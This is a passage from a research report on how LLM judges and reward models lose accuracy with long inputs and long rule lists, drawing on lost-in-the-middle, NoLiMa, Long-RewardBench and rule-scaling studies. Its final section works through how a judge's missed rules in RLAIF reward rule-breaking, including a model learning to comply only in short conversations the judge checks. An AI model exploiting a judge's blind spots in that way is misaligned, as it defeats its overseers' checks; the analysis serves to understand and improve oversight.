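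Training data may be a third cause. It may contain too few long texts with a crucial detail in the middle for a model to learn to use information there. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial questions. Each answer depended on one or more segments of about 128 tokens within an input of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The trained model lost much less information from the middle, which suggests that suitable training can correct the bias even if training data did not cause it.

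Instruction tuning does not seem to cause the bias, even though its training examples usually put the instruction first. Liu and colleagues found the same curve in MPT-30B before and after tuning. They also found that the smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the input, while the two larger ones favoured both ends. Models from one family can therefore underuse different parts of the same specification.

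### When the words do not match

Many early tests of long inputs hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked for it in nearly the same words, so a model could pass by matching vocabulary. NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", is a test that removes this shared wording. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) illustrates it with the hidden sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and a question about which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

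*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises the original NoLiMa results, which cover 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. All 13 did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them had lost more than half of their short-input accuracy. GPT-4o lost less, dropping from 99.3% to 69.7%.

How much a model's performance drops on longer inputs can depend heavily on the type of task. On a more conventional question-answering test, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell by about a tenth, from 86.4% at 4,000 tokens to 77.0% at 32,000. Its NoLiMa score fell by more than half over the same range. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports both results for the model without the paper's adjustment.

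Applying a specification often resembles NoLiMa, because a rule and the text it covers may share few words. A rule may prohibit "facilitating the sale of regulated goods" while the post reads "fresh menu tonight, message me". A judge that finds rules mainly through shared words will do better on posts that use the policy's vocabulary, and posts written to evade the policy probably avoid that vocabulary.

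Similar wording can also mislead models. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the relevant passage in the input and surrounded it with either random passages or ones that a search system had retrieved for the question. The retrieved passages lowered NoLiMa scores more, and the gap grew with their number.

*Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Hong and colleagues at the database company Chroma, extended this kind of testing to 18 commercial and open models. According to Eliav's summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none retrieved information reliably across its full advertised context window.

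### Length without distraction

A long input can also reduce accuracy even when the model can retrieve the right text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted filler between the information and the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

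Du and colleagues first used essays as filler, which might distract a model. They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the attention calculation ignored it.

| Task, Llama-3.1-8B | No filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 |
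| General knowledge | 62.8% | −21.1 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 |

Dilution cannot explain these losses, because with the filler masked, the softmax divided its weight among the same tokens as in the short version. Only their distance from the question had changed, which suggests that the losses come from position encodings and how the model learned to use them.

The larger commercial models of the time lost much less when the filler was blank space. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 improved by about 6 points on the mathematics. Du and colleagues could not mask tokens inside these commercial models, so their performance on the stricter test is unknown. The large losses are more relevant to cheap judges and guard models, many of which are about the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

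The recitation result means that a judge can quote the right rule accurately and still reason wrongly from it, so the quotation is weak evidence that the judge applied the rule properly. However, Du and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, another small model, recovered much of its accuracy when it copied out the relevant material and then solved the problem from that copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, its score on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

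Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, put more emphasis on whether the model finds the relevant text. They asked six open models yes-or-no questions that required combining facts, along with simpler questions about whether one of those facts was in the input. When a model got the simpler question right, it answered the harder one correctly 72% to 82% of the time. When it got the simpler question wrong, it answered the harder one correctly only 35% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The two studies are compatible, because a model usually has to find the relevant text to answer correctly but can still fail after finding it.

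### How the pattern changes as the window fills

Veseli and colleagues suggest that some researchers could not reproduce the weakness in the middle because earlier studies compared inputs by absolute length rather than by the share of the window they filled. An input of 6,000 tokens nearly fills one model's window but takes up a small part of another's. Veseli and colleagues tested windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filled them to between 6% and 100%, and placed the relevant text at the start, middle or end.

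When the input filled up to about half the context window, models did worst with text in the middle. In longer inputs, accuracy on text at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy on text at the end held up. When the input filled the window, models generally did best with text at the end and often did worst with text at the start. *HELMET* (2024) had already found something similar in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, where several models recalled facts from the middle better than facts from the start.

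If judges behave the same way, the length of the content being judged affects which rules they are most likely to miss. OpenAI's judging input of about 55,800 tokens fills 43% of a gpt-oss model's context window. With a short conversation at the end, the judge would be most likely to miss rules in the middle of the specification. A 20,000-token transcript would bring the input to about 58% of the window, and the judge would then be most likely to miss the opening rules. The same input would fill far less of GPT-5's window, so changing the judge could also change which rules are missed.

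This is an extrapolation from six open models, none newer than early 2025, that were answering short factual questions. Developers often move their most important rule to the beginning because of the 2023 result, but the extrapolation suggests that this may be a poor position once the context window is more than half full.

### What the newest models score

By late 2026 the best models had almost solved some demanding retrieval tests. One is MRCR, a long artificial conversation in which the user repeatedly makes nearly the same request, for example for a poem on a particular subject. In the version with eight requests, the model must reproduce one specific reply, such as the third. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of links between points and must follow them to find, for example, every point a given number of steps from a starting point.

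OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives MRCR scores for that model and its predecessor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* covers a smaller model from mid-2026. The Claude figures are Anthropic's own, as summarised by the website Agentpedia.

| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight requests | 100.0% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
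| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, eight requests | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | MRCR, eight requests | 77.3% (128,000, average) | 26.6% (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, following links | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, following links | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |

The GraphWalks scores, out of 100, combine the share of correct points that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for a model released in November 2026, includes no long-context test in its benchmark table.

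GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a frontier judge could probably find a known passage in a 55,000-token specification. In both tests, however, the model is told what to look for. A judge has to work out which rules are relevant to a post, and the post may share no words with those rules.

The scores OpenAI reports are also each model's highest at any reasoning setting, whereas an operator with millions of posts to check will usually choose a cheaper setting or a smaller model. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, the input for the 59,600 verdicts OpenAI collected for each model it tested would cost about $33,000, before discounts for reusing the same text.

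In a recent independent comparison, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. He then asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about individual entries. Recall stayed close to perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower on MRCR at a similar length, probably because MRCR contains nearly identical requests, while each of Eliav's entries had a unique name.

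Layout also affected accuracy near the limit. Eliav presented the same facts as plain text, prose, Markdown and tables. No format was consistently best, but one model's accuracy at 128,000 tokens varied by 48 percentage points between formats.

Most failures in this experiment were refusals to answer. Refusals rose from none to between 79% and 90% near a model's limit, and no model made up an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text. This is reassuring for a question-answering system, because the user can see that something went wrong, but less so for a judge, because failing to find a relevant rule can lead directly to a verdict of "safe".

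### How many rules a model can handle

Having more rules also makes it harder for a judge to handle all of them correctly. If a judge handles each rule correctly with probability *p*, and its errors on different rules are independent, it handles all *K* rules correctly with probability p^K.

| Accuracy on each rule | 10 rules | 30 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 45% |
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 9% |
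| 95% | 60% | 21% | 2% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of compliant texts under each of 30 rules, it will flag 26% of compliant texts under at least one.

When rules differ in difficulty, the probabilities of following them multiply in the same way. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on 15 types of instruction, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, which range from 62% to 100%. The three hardest concern the number of characters or sentences. GPT-4o would follow all three in one request about 37% of the time, even if it followed each one as well as it did alone.

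The formula is a baseline. Results below it suggest that the rules interfere with each other, so accuracy on each rule falls as the list grows. Results can exceed the baseline when errors cluster in a few difficult texts and the others are entirely correct.

IFScale (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by telling them to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. A program counted how many of the words appeared. Kutomanov reports that the best model included 68% of the words when there were 500. On the longest lists, most errors were omissions.

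The models' accuracy declined in different ways as the list of words grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly. A developer who tests a reasoning model with 50 rules may therefore learn little about how it will do with 200. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost much of their accuracy early. Position mattered most at 150 to 200 words, where models missed words late in the list noticeably more often than early ones. In the longest lists, the errors were spread evenly.

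Eliav tested the same idea in 2026 with newer models, giving them between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules were more varied and included word limits, forbidden words and exact opening lines. Once there were 80 rules, none of the five models produced an answer that followed all of them. This was true for every format, and whether the rules were in the system message or the user's message.

This result may be less bad than it sounds, because a model can follow individual rules accurately and still never write a perfect answer. Each model wrote 160 answers with 80 rules. If a model followed each rule 94% of the time, independently of the others, we would expect about one perfect answer in 160, so getting none would be unsurprising. In a compliance check, though, even a single missed rule may be important.

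Longer lists are also longer texts, so these studies do not fully separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of length. An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov describes, does so by holding the length of the input constant. A model reads a stream of updates to named values and must give the latest value for each name. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46.

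Kutomanov tried to measure the limit in his own experiment. He gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text, which made every rule equally simple and let a program check each replacement. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making at least 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. If the same pattern holds for judging, a text to which many rules apply will be harder to judge than one to which few apply, even under the same specification.

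These experiments all measure how well models follow rules, whereas a judge checks whether someone else followed them, which should remove part of the difficulty. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing conflict between instructions was an important reason performance fell as more were added. A writer cannot satisfy two incompatible instructions, but a judge can consider both and apply the specification's order of priority.

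A judge can also go through the rules one by one if it writes enough. Without a rubric, the roughly 950 tokens OpenAI's judge wrote per verdict would come to about four for each of the Model Spec's 225 test areas, so it would have to dismiss most areas without writing anything about them.

Direct evidence on how well judges check instructions is less encouraging than the argument about conflict. Kutomanov notes that *When Instructions Multiply* compared a judge model with a program on answers to prompts with ten instructions. The judge's verdicts implied that 65.7% of the answers followed all ten, but the program's checks showed that only 21.3% did, so at least two-thirds of the answers the judge passed had broken an instruction. Some of these errors are probably miscounts rather than overlooked rules, because several instructions required exact counts of characters or sentences, which language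 models often get wrong.

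## How accurate judges and reward models are on long inputs

Several research groups have tested judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In nearly all of these tests, the material being judged, such as a source document or a reply, is long, while the judge's instructions are short. The results show how well judges handle long material, but they are only indirect evidence of how well judges handle a long specification.

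### Long-RewardBench

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 test items of about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each item contains a question, a long source text and two to four replies. The items cover seven tasks: answering questions about documents, summarising, safety, learning from examples in the input, citing sources, code and mathematics.

The researchers took questions with known answers from existing tests, had various models answer them, and scored the replies automatically, for instance by their overlap with a reference summary. To make sure some replies were clearly worse, they also degraded the input to the model that wrote them, either by cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from the source text or by adding distracting material. In 1,000 items the judge picks the better of two replies, and in the other 900 it ranks two, three or four replies.

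Tang and colleagues first tested four judges on pairs drawn from questions about a single document and from artificial reasoning problems, with 150 pairs at each of seven lengths. Below 1,000 tokens, Skywork-Critic-70B almost always judged the document pairs correctly. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges scored below 50%, and none recovered consistently at longer lengths. Qwen3-8B did about as well as judges nearly nine times its size.

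The main evaluation used all seven tasks and gave more mixed results. These are the scores on pairs, rounded to whole percentages:

| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% |
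| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the four judges in the first test, but it scored 74.9% at 4,000 tokens in this one. The early drop below 50% therefore applies to two kinds of question and is not a general limit at 4,000 tokens.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B had their highest scores on the longest items, probably partly because the mix of tasks changes with length. Of the benchmark's 140 safety items, 107 are in the 4,000-token group and none are in groups above 16,000. Gemini got only 37.9% of the safety pairs right. Nearly half of the 128,000-token items are questions about a single document, and Gemini scored 65.4% on document questions overall.

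### Scores far below chance

Several judges scored far below the roughly 50% that guessing would produce, though Tang and colleagues call accuracy below 50% near-random. On the 128,000-token reasoning problems in the first test, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0%, which guessing on 150 pairs would essentially never produce.

A judge can fail by preferring the worse reply or by returning text that the scoring program cannot read as a preference. If both count as wrong, the reported accuracy is *v* × *a*, where *v* is the share of readable answers and *a* is the accuracy among them. A judge that gives readable answers 60% of the time and guesses between the two replies would score about 30%, and so would a judge that gives readable answers 30% of the time and is always right when it does.

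Con-J-Qwen2-7B scored 16.8% at 32,000 tokens. Unless its readable preferences were worse than guesses, at least two-thirds of its answers were unusable. The researchers read outputs from failing judges and found replies that ignored the required format or the source text, and explanations that contradicted the stated choice. The program can still read the choice when the explanation contradicts it, so the contradiction goes unnoticed.

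Some of the zeros probably occurred simply because the inputs exceeded the models' context windows. Gemma-2-27B has a window of about 8,000 tokens, so it could not have read a 16,000-token item in full. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, whose window Xu and colleagues also list as 8,000 tokens, likewise fell to zero at 16,000 tokens and above.

Reward models that return only a number always yield a verdict, because a program can compare any two numbers. One such model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly in about 72% of the pairs, with each task weighted by its number of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model that writes out its choice, chose correctly in about 59%. This suggests that many of the written judges' errors came from failing to give a verdict, although the two models also differ in their training.

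The ranking scores are harder to interpret because the paper's results table and appendix imply different scoring methods. The table gives the score for guessing as 16.7% with three replies and 4.2% with four, which are the chances of getting the whole order right. The appendix defines the score as the share of replies placed in the correct position. By that definition, guessing would score 33.3% with three replies and 25% with four, and its overall score would be about 43.4% instead of the published 37.5%.

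Skywork-Critic-8B scored 49% to 60% on every pairwise task but almost zero on rankings, even with only two replies to rank. It can evidently compare two replies, so it probably failed to produce rankings in the expected format. But format cannot explain why Skywork-Reward-V2 scored only 41% on two-reply rankings, so some of the ranking labels may be unreliable.

Unreadable answers from a judge are less dangerous to its operator than wrong preferences, because a program can count the unreadable answers. A benchmark that combines the two can make a judge seem less able than it is, and does not show how many of the judge's errors would go unnoticed.

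### Training a judge for long inputs

One remedy is to extend the context window. Tang and colleagues tried two standard ways to extend Con-J-Qwen2-7B's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. YaRN rescales the model's position encodings without further training, and the other method fine-tunes the model on long examples. Both improved long-input accuracy somewhat but clearly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, an older test with short inputs. At 128,000 tokens, input length also strongly biased the verdicts.

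The experiment does not show what caused the loss on short inputs. Rescaling changes the position signals in short texts too, so they no longer match the distances the model was trained on. Fine-tuning mainly on long examples can also overwrite what a model learned about short ones.

The researchers' own method has two stages. The first teaches the judge to find the relevant passages and to answer in the required format:

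1. Find the passages in a long text that matter for judging a reply.
2. Give only those passages to a strong model, which can judge a short text more reliably, and record its verdict and explanation.
3. Put the discarded text back until the input reaches the target length.
4. Train the judge to give the recorded verdict on the long version, mixing in ordinary short examples so that it keeps its existing skill.

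The second stage is meant to make the verdict and explanation agree. Several strong models score each reply separately and explain their scores. The researchers treat the judgment with the most agreement as preferred and those with little agreement as rejected, then train on the contrast using a variant of DPO. The two stages together used under 4 billion tokens and took at most 36 hours per model on eight A100 chips.

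| Judge | Long-RewardBench: before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | RewardBench: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 84.4 / 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 32.8 | 36.1 | 37.8 | 82.1 / 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 70.6 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 81.5 / 78.1 |

Qwen3-8B's final ranking score of 43.9 is slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9, but guessing would earn 43.4 if the appendix describes the score correctly. On the pairs, which are more informative, Qwen3-8B improved from about 41% to 61%, and from 25.2% to 87.0% on those of 128,000 tokens. The 87% shows that the trained judge's preferences are much better than guesses, but not how much training improved them. A judge that already preferred the right reply but often gave unreadable answers could gain as much just by learning the format.

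Those preferences may not all transfer to ordinary replies. The researchers made many of the worse replies, in both the training data and the test, by disturbing the text that the writing model read, so a judge could learn to recognise traces of that damage. In a more practical trial, they used the trained Con-J judge to choose the better reply in each pair for further training of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's average score on a separate long-text test rose slightly, from 35.0 to 35.9, while training on the original judge's choices lowered it to 34.6.

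### Newer judges on the same benchmark

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 *decision models* with larger judges that can write out their reasoning. A decision model answers a fixed type of question, such as which of two replies is better, by returning a probability for each option. It writes no text, so formatting errors cannot invalidate its answer, and it is much cheaper to run.

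For the long-input test, Subramanian sampled 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench, with lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The smallest decision model in the comparison, Kev-4B, could read only 216 of them. These are the results on those 216 pairs, with the number at each length in brackets:

| Judge | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |
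| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| d1-ultra | 76.3% | 66.1% | 39.6% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |

Kev-4B's accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 averaged 81% and showed no steady decline. Kev-4B's drop amounts to 11 fewer correct answers out of 59, and the questions differed between the two lengths, so its exact size is uncertain. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 both did worst at 16,000 tokens and then improved, which suggests the pairs at that length were harder.

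The 64,000-token column has too few pairs to support a conclusion. Kev-4B got four of nine right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Even the full sample has only 17 pairs at that length.

The row for d1-ultra mostly reflects rejected inputs rather than long-context degradation. This model and Microsoft Decision-1 have 32,000-token windows, and the service returned an error for most of the longer items. With those errors counted as wrong answers, the two models scored 45.9% and 45.5% on all 243 pairs, compared with 73.8% and 70.4% on the pairs the service accepted. The accepted pairs were shorter, so the higher scores do not show how the models would do on longer ones.

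The best decision models have a separate weakness on long inputs. On five tests with shorter inputs, Subramanian found no statistically significant difference between five of these models and GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off. On the long pairs, the strongest scored 10 to 12 points lower than GPT-5.6. A developer who chose a cheap judge using short tests would not see this gap.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6's accuracy on long inputs only slightly, from 81.3% to 82.7%. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult but shorter pairs, it raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1%.

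### Long replies and agent transcripts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long replies. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, chains of reasoning and medical reviews. These replies average about 9,250 tokens, compared with under 450 in earlier judge benchmarks. Experts supplied the reference judgments.

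The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material to compare against, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations of judge and setting was 56.4%. As in Long-RewardBench, Chen and colleagues counted it as an error when an input overflowed the context window or a judge refused to score it. Some tasks were large enough to overflow a context window, since four scientific surveys of average length come to about 115,000 tokens before the judge receives any reference or rubric.

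The effect of length varied by task. The researchers split each dataset into four equal groups by reply length and tested four strong judges. Accuracy generally fell as replies got longer on surveys, chains of reasoning and one set of research reports. On another set of reports it peaked in the second-shortest group, and on creative writing it did not fall.

Long replies can also mislead a judge by appearing thorough. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The reply was about 12,000 tokens but had only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge needed to notice that the reply barely addressed the question, so finding the relevant passage would not have helped.

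Adding criteria to the input often helped. On the older set of research reports, a rubric raised average agreement from about 55% to 71%. But adding more material beyond the rubric did not always help. GPT-5.2 agreed with experts about the structure of surveys 71.5% of the time with a rubric, but only 15.5% with a rubric and reference material. With agreement that low, the rest probably includes tied or failed judgments as well as wrong ones.

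Judges of agents get similarly long inputs, because an agent's transcript grows with every step. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that compared two transcripts in one input, which doubles the input's length.

*MemoryRewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models judge another model's memory management during a long task. Most stayed above 50% accuracy up to 64,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell sharply at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Qwen2.5-72B was one of only two models that stayed mostly stable when the order of the candidates changed. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B differed in the same way on Long-RewardBench, so the difference is less likely to come from the design of one benchmark.

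### Judging against supplied documents

Judging on Xu and colleagues' benchmark, where o1 scored 55%, is closer to applying a specification, because the judge must check replies against a supplied text and apply criteria in a fixed order. The judge first checks whether each reply was right to answer or decline. If both replies answer, the judge compares them on faithfulness to the source, then completeness, then conciseness.

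Accuracy generally fell as the source text got longer, even though the texts were short by current standards. They averaged about 1,050 tokens, and the longest fifth had about 1,200 or more. GPT-4o's accuracy fell relatively more than o1's, while the accuracy of SFRJudge-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, stayed stable.

Judges also did worse on longer replies. With source texts of more than about 1,000 tokens, six strong judges averaged 64% on the shortest replies and 21% on the longest. On the shortest replies, they did no worse with long sources than with short ones. The kinds of question also varied with length, so length may not explain the whole difference.

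Judges sometimes reached the correct verdict using the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations for their correct verdicts and check which criterion each judge had used. When they counted only the verdicts based on the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. A developer who checks only the verdicts would overestimate how often these judges apply the intended criterion.

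The researchers also shortened the instructions, giving each judge only the relevant criterion instead of the full sequence. The average gain was small and came mostly from cases where the right choice was to decline or be concise. The comparison removed only a few criteria, so it provides little evidence about the effect of shortening a specification with dozens of rules.

### When only the specification changes

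Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, kept the judged material fixed and lengthened the specification. They simplified OpenAI's Model Spec to 57 rules and collected 500 exchanges between users and AI models. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed each exchange under one rule at a time and under sets of 2 to 57 rules. The researchers repeated every call five times to average out random variation.

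In one exchange, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI model replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, the violation rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules when the judge saw the full set of rules, and nearly all of these changes were decreases. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being warm or creative. But all six judges also became less likely to flag violations of a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given.

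The judges considered each rule but applied it more leniently when other rules surrounded it. In this comparison, Liao and colleagues required the judges to give a separate verdict on every rule before an overall verdict, which almost always agreed with the separate ones.

The researchers also measured how often the verdict on a whole set of rules disagreed with the combined verdict on the individual rules. Disagreement rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of this rise may come from how they combined the individual verdicts, because one flagged rule made the combined verdict a violation. If the judge falsely flagged each rule in 1% of compliant texts, independently of the other rules, the combined verdict would be wrong for 2% of those texts with two rules and 44% with 57. Disagreement would then grow even if the judge made no mistakes with the full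 set.

The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem, but it does not show which verdict is correct. A rule judged alone can look broken when another rule permits the behaviour. For example, a roast that the user asked for can look like a violation of the default against abuse. Liao and colleagues reduced this risk by always including the rules about how to interpret other rules and any rules that the tested rule mentioned. Still, without known right answers, the lower violation rates could reflect missed violations, fewer false alarms or both. The text also grew with the number of rules, as in most studies of long rule lists.

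*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini as a judge of transcripts in which AI agents handled airline and retail customers, once with the company's full policy and once without it. The judge agreed with human labels on policy compliance 67.1% of the time with the policy and 67.2% without it. Calling every transcript compliant would have agreed 68.8% of the time. In 11 of the labelled cases, the agent had changed a customer's records when it should not have, and the judge passed all 11 both times.

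The same work includes a direct test of truncation. The program had shortened long transcripts by removing the middle, which affected 57 of the 120 labelled cases. Restoring the full text changed agreement by at most two percentage points. This is weak evidence that truncation is harmless, because a judge that gains nothing from the whole policy has little accuracy for truncation to reduce. Policy compliance was also hard for people to judge. The two annotators initially agreed on only 65% of cases.

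Adding checks can also make a judge stricter. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge given the first 4, 8 or 12 items from one generated checklist passed 20.8%, 2.1% and 4.2% of reports, respectively. A longer checklist gives a report more ways to fail, so a lower pass rate does not mean the judge applied each item more accurately.

None of these experiments keeps the number of rules fixed while making their wording longer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares existing criteria of different lengths and finds no consistent relation between length and a decision model's accuracy. It calls this test weak because each set contained few criteria. In one set, accuracy rose with criterion length, but that set had only six criteria, whose lengths differed by at most nine words.

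## How missed rules change what AI feedback teaches

A violation that the judge misses makes a score wrong in evaluation, but in RLAIF it also changes the model, because training makes high-scoring replies more common. The model can learn to break a rule that its judge overlooks if breaking it makes replies more useful or pleasing.

### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose the reward for a reply is its helpfulness score, minus a penalty *L* if the judge flags a violation. Breaking one particular rule raises helpfulness by *H*. The judge flags a share *d* of replies that break the rule and a share *f* of replies that follow it, so violating replies lose *dL* on average and compliant ones lose *fL*. Training discourages the violation only if

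(d − f) × L > H

For example, suppose the penalty is 1, a compliant reply scores 0.7 for helpfulness, and a violating reply scores 0.9 because it gives the user something the rule forbids. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the compliant reply earns 0.7 and the violating reply earns 0.9 − *d* on average, where *d* is the detection rate. At a detection rate of 90%, the violating reply earns nothing. At 20%, both replies earn 0.7. Below 20%, the violating reply earns more, so a judge that catches one violation in ten would train the model to break the rule.

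The condition gives the direction of the change but not its size. Developers often limit the change by charging the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the charge is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a violating reply over a compliant one by

e^((H − (d − f)L) / β)

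With β = 0.1 and a judge that never flags the violation, the odds of a violation rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that broke the rule in 5% of its replies would then break it in 28%. With β = 0.05, the rate would be 74%. If the judge caught 90% of violations, the rate at β = 0.1 would fall to about one reply in 20,000. These figures assume that the model sometimes breaks the rule during training, because otherwise it cannot learn that violations increase its reward.

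If a length limit removes a rule from the judge's input only when the conversation is long, the judge penalizes violations in short conversations but not in long ones. The model being trained can tell the two apart, so it could learn to follow the rule only in short conversations. A developer who then tested it only on short prompts would miss the violations.

The reasoning above relies on a simple model of training. No published study appears to have compared a model trained with a judge that read a whole specification to one trained with a judge that read a truncated copy.

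### Why a larger penalty cannot replace a missing rule

A developer who knows that detection is weak can raise the penalty, but the penalty must exceed *H* / (*d* − *f*). The table uses the same gain of 0.2 and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Detection rate | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 7% | 10 |
| 5% | No penalty is large enough |

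The last row shows the case where the rule was truncated. The judge may still flag some replies for other reasons, but its flags no longer depend on whether the reply breaks the missing rule, so *d* equals *f*. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lowers both average scores by the same amount and leaves the violating reply 0.2 ahead.

Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the model can refuse the request, which scores 0.3 for helpfulness and never triggers a flag. Once the penalty exceeds 8, a useful, compliant reply scores lower than a refusal. With a detection rate of 10%, a penalty between 4 and 8 would still make the compliant reply the best choice. With 7%, no size of penalty would, because violating the rule scores highest until the penalty reaches about 8.6, and refusing scores highest after that.

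More training examples or repeated votes do not help either, because a judge without the rule still flags violating and compliant replies equally often.

The size of the penalty matters less when a developer uses the scores only to pick the better of two replies, as in DPO. Once *L* is greater than *H*, the compliant reply wins whenever the judge flags the violating reply and not the compliant one. If the judge's errors on the two replies are independent, this happens with probability *d*(1 − *f*). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge has to detect about 53% of violations for the compliant reply to win more than half the time, however large the penalty is.

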